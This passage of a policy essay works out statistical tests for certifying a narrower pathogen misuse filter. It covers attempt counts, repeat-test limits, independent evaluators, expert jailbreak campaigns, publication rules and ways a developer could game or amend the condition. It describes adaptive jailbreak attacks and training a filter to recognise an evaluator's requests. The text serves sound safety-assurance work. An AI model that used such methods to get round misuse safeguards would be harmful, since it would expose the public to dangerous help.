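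If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, testers set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 3,000 attempts, *p* is 0.000998, just under one in 1,000. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives the exact minimum as 2,995 attempts. A clean test of 299 attempts would support only a rate below one in 100.

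This standard is demanding compared with current practice. Kaur examined eight public test suites, and the largest had 2,100 prompts. A system that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 on average would give no harmful answers on a suite of 520 prompts 59 per cent of the time.

"95 per cent confidence" means that a system at one in 1,000 would pass only about 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, a distinction that *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) also stresses. That chance depends on how good the filters were to begin with.

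Suppose every filter is either bad, failing on average once in 1,000 attempts, or good, failing once in 10,000. If a fifth of the filters that developers submit are bad, under 2 per cent of those that pass a 3,000-attempt test will be bad. If four fifths are bad, about 21 per cent of those that pass will be. A pass therefore deserves less trust when the developer has a careless record.

### An outside evaluator and a limit on repeat tests

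The draft now allows the developer to switch filters if none of 3,000 attempts succeeds. It should also name, before the first test, who will write the requests, run them and grade the answers, so that the developer can't look for a lenient evaluator after a failure.

The evaluator's fee should not depend on the result, and its testers should not hold shares in the developer. Clymer and colleagues would also pay red-teamers large sums for getting past the safeguards, because weak safeguards can look strong when attackers are bored. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California must set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, which is meant to make them easier to identify.

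Even with an outside evaluator, a developer can keep requesting tests until one passes. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, a single 3,000-attempt test passes by luck about 5 per cent of the time. The chance that ten such tests all fail is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so at least one passes about 40 per cent of the time even if the filter has not improved.

The overall chance of passing by luck across ten tests stays at 5 per cent only if the chance on each test is about 0.5 per cent. That takes about 5,300 attempts per test.

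| True success rate | Passes one test of 3,000 | Passes at least one of ten | Passes one test of 5,300 | Passes at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2 per cent | 2 per cent | under 0.01 per cent | under 0.1 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 per cent | 40 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22 per cent | 92 per cent | 7 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74 per cent | over 99.9 per cent | 59 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |

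As the bottom row shows, a filter ten times better than the threshold still fails a 5,300-attempt test 41 per cent of the time, because a single successful attempt fails it. The developer could reduce that risk by negotiating a different pass mark in advance. A test that allowed one success would need about 7,400 attempts to give the same protection, but the better filter would pass it 83 per cent of the time.

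Another design requires more attempts in each successive test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* describes certificates that cap the chance of ever approving a bad system, however long testing continues. A developer could get the same effect by allowing a 2.5 per cent chance of a lucky pass in the first test and halving it each time. The first test would need about 3,700 attempts, and each later one about 700 more than the one before. A developer who passes by the third test would need fewer attempts in total than under the plan of ten equal tests, and the number of tests needs no fixed limit.

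The limit has to cover every version of the filter, or the developer could change one trivial setting and start counting again. Private rehearsals don't need to count if the evaluator writes new requests for the official test.

### Publishing results and restoring the filter

The draft requires the evaluator to publish every result within 14 days, including failures, without needing the developer's permission. Otherwise, outsiders might hear only about the one test that passed, which would make the limit of ten tests useless. The evaluator would publish the number of attempts and successes, the version tested and how similar the requests were to one another, but not the requests themselves.

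That is more than developers usually disclose. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents showed how far the trials depended on one another.

The developer must wait 30 days after a passing result is published before it switches filters. This gives critics time to find a flaw while the broad filter is still running. OpenAI did not give critics that time when it restarted training, because it announced the restart 22 days afterward.

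The last addition is a rule for restoring the broad filter. Each month the evaluator tries 1,000 new requests, and the developer restores the broad filter if two or more succeed. This smaller check works better than repeating the admission test every month, because a filter that lets through one in 10,000 requests would fail that test in 41 per cent of months and users would face frequent reversals.

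A filter with a rate of one in 10,000 would trigger that rule in about 0.5 per cent of months, while one that had deteriorated to one in 200 would trigger it in 96 per cent. The check is weak against smaller declines. A filter at exactly one in 1,000 would trigger it in only 26 per cent of months, though such declines would probably show up within about six months.

### Attackers who learn from failure

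All these figures assume that an attacker learns nothing from one attempt that helps with the next. Real attackers try a request, see which words the filter blocks, and change their approach. Once they find a universal jailbreak, they can also reuse it.

Kaur answers this by counting 100 requests from one expert, each based on the response to the last, as a single trial. A second trial requires a different person to start again, with no knowledge shared between the two.

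Even a fixed list of requests may contain fewer independent trials than it seems, because writers often produce many variations on one idea. Suppose the 5,300 requests come in groups of 25 similar ones, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. The test is then equivalent to about 1,560 independent attempts, and a clean result supports a rate below roughly one in 520. The evaluator would need about 18,000 requests to get the equivalent of 5,300 independent attempts. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate.

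Testing more requests doesn't account for an attacker who learns, so the draft needs a separate test in which teams of experts each get 200 hours to look for a universal jailbreak. Each team's campaign counts as one trial. If three out of three campaigns fail, that shows with 95 per cent confidence only that a new team's chance of success is below 63 per cent. Showing that it is below 10 per cent takes 29 failed campaigns without a success, or 5,800 hours of expert work.

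Using eight teams is a compromise between passing weak filters and failing stronger ones. A filter that each team had an even chance of breaking would survive all eight 0.4 per cent of the time. If the test were run ten times, that filter would pass at least once about 4 per cent of the time. But a much better filter, which each team had only a 10 per cent chance of breaking, would fail the eight-team test more often than it passed.

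A failed campaign also means little if the testers were unskilled. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which testers first measure how often the same method breaks a system known to be unsafe. If they break a deliberately weakened filter nine times in ten and would break an acceptable one only one time in ten, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the filter is unsafe by a factor of nine. If they would break both equally often, the failure is no evidence either way. The Google DeepMind paper also suggests giving testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to stand in for more determined attackers.

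### The condition in full

With both tests, the draft reads:

> For this model, we may replace the broad pathogen filter with the narrow one only if the named evaluator finds that the system with the narrow filter passes two tests. In the first, the evaluator makes 5,300 separate harmful requests that are new to us, and no answer gives at least half the help that the unfiltered model would. In the second, eight expert teams work separately for 200 hours each, and none finds a universal jailbreak. Similar teams must already have broken a deliberately weakened version. We may take the pair of tests at most ten times, counting every version of the filter. The evaluator will publish each result within 14 days, and we will wait 30 days after it publishes a pass before we change anything. After the change, the evaluator will try 1,000 new requests a month. We will restore the broad filter within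 48 hours if two or more succeed, or if anyone shows the evaluator a universal jailbreak.

This condition is far longer than "good enough", and a developer would need lawyers and testers to agree on the terms. But an outsider with the published results could tell whether the developer had kept to it. The condition can still fail in at least four ways.

### If the developer games the measure

A developer could train the narrow filter to recognise the evaluator's style of request without making it better at stopping real attackers. The filter would then meet the numerical condition without falsified results, much as a company could worsen its model's perplexity score without weakening the model. A clean result on one set of requests is evidence about a different set only if there is reason to think the two are alike.

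The developer could also argue that two mediocre safeguards add up to a strong one, but this works only if their failures are independent. If the filter misses one harmful request in 100 and the model's training to refuse fails on one in 100, the chance that both fail would then be one in 10,000. *R-BED* points out that, without evidence of independence, that chance could be as high as one in 100, since the same clever wording might defeat both.

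The evaluator can fix this by attacking the complete system and writing new requests for every test, based on methods that real attackers have used. This takes a lot of specialists' time and makes results harder to compare between tests. Because the requests stay secret, the public must also trust that the evaluator wrote good ones.

### If the threat changes

The tests cover only one model and the attackers of one period. A later model may give much more dangerous help in the one answer in 1,000 that gets through, so the same rate would mean more harm. Someone may also publish a new attack the week after the filter passes the tests.

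Monthly checks catch some of this, but their value depends on how quickly an attack can cause harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated a case in which the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices needed a long time to carry out an attack. A response within one month would have been fast enough in that case, but they note that it would be too slow for harm that someone could cause in a few days.

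The draft already applies to only one model, so each release needs a new test. The developer could add that a pass expires after six months, or sooner if the evaluator finds a new kind of attack. Every renewal would require at least another 5,300 requests and 1,600 hours of expert work, and customers who relied on the narrow filter might lose it while they waited. For fast-moving harms, it may be better to keep the broad filter.

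### If the developer amends the condition first

A developer that expects to fail the test could rewrite the condition beforehand, as Anthropic rewrote its policy without invoking the competitor clause. The law in two large markets mainly requires the developer to explain the change afterwards.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If they make a "material modification" to one, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define this term. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to keep a changelog of how and why they updated a framework, and to give the EU's AI Office the update within five business days of confirming it. Neither rule requires public notice before a change or proof that the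 developer met its old condition.

California requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the draft would still gain some force if the developer put it in its framework. Dropping the broad filter without a pass would then break the law. But ARI, a campaign group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

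The developer can close most of this gap itself by promising that any amendment that weakens the condition will take effect only 90 days after publication, and never between a failed test and the next one. The notice would have to show the old wording beside the new, because outcome switching is hard to spot when changes go unannounced. Amendments that tighten the condition could take effect at once.

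The drawback is that the developer must wait three months to correct its mistakes. If the test turned out to block a harmless and valuable filter, vaccine researchers would continue to be turned away until the notice period ended. The developer could also amend the 90-day rule, unless it put the promise in a contract with customers or the evaluator, or a regulator enforced it.

### If a pass becomes a duty to loosen

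The draft says the developer *may* change the filter, but after a passing result is published, people inside the company could easily treat that as *must*. The sales team would have told customers to expect the narrow filter, and anyone who still had doubts would have to explain why the agreed test was no longer good enough.

They might have excellent reasons. The tests measure whether the filter can stop dangerous requests, so the results would not reflect a new finding that the model helps with a pathogen nobody had thought to test for. A second decision would let them act on those reasons, much as the five-factor test lets officials keep protecting a species that has met a target set too low.

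A similar check here would require a named executive to sign a separate decision after the 30-day wait. The decision would state what the tests did not cover and why the change is still justified. The evaluator could add its own view. Either the executive or the board could decline to loosen the safeguard without having to prove the test was wrong.

That freedom makes a pass worth less to the developer. Its engineers could spend a year improving the narrow filter, pass both tests and still not be allowed to use it. If that happened often, they would have less reason to try. Requiring written reasons for a refusal as well would partly solve this, because the engineers would at least know what to fix.
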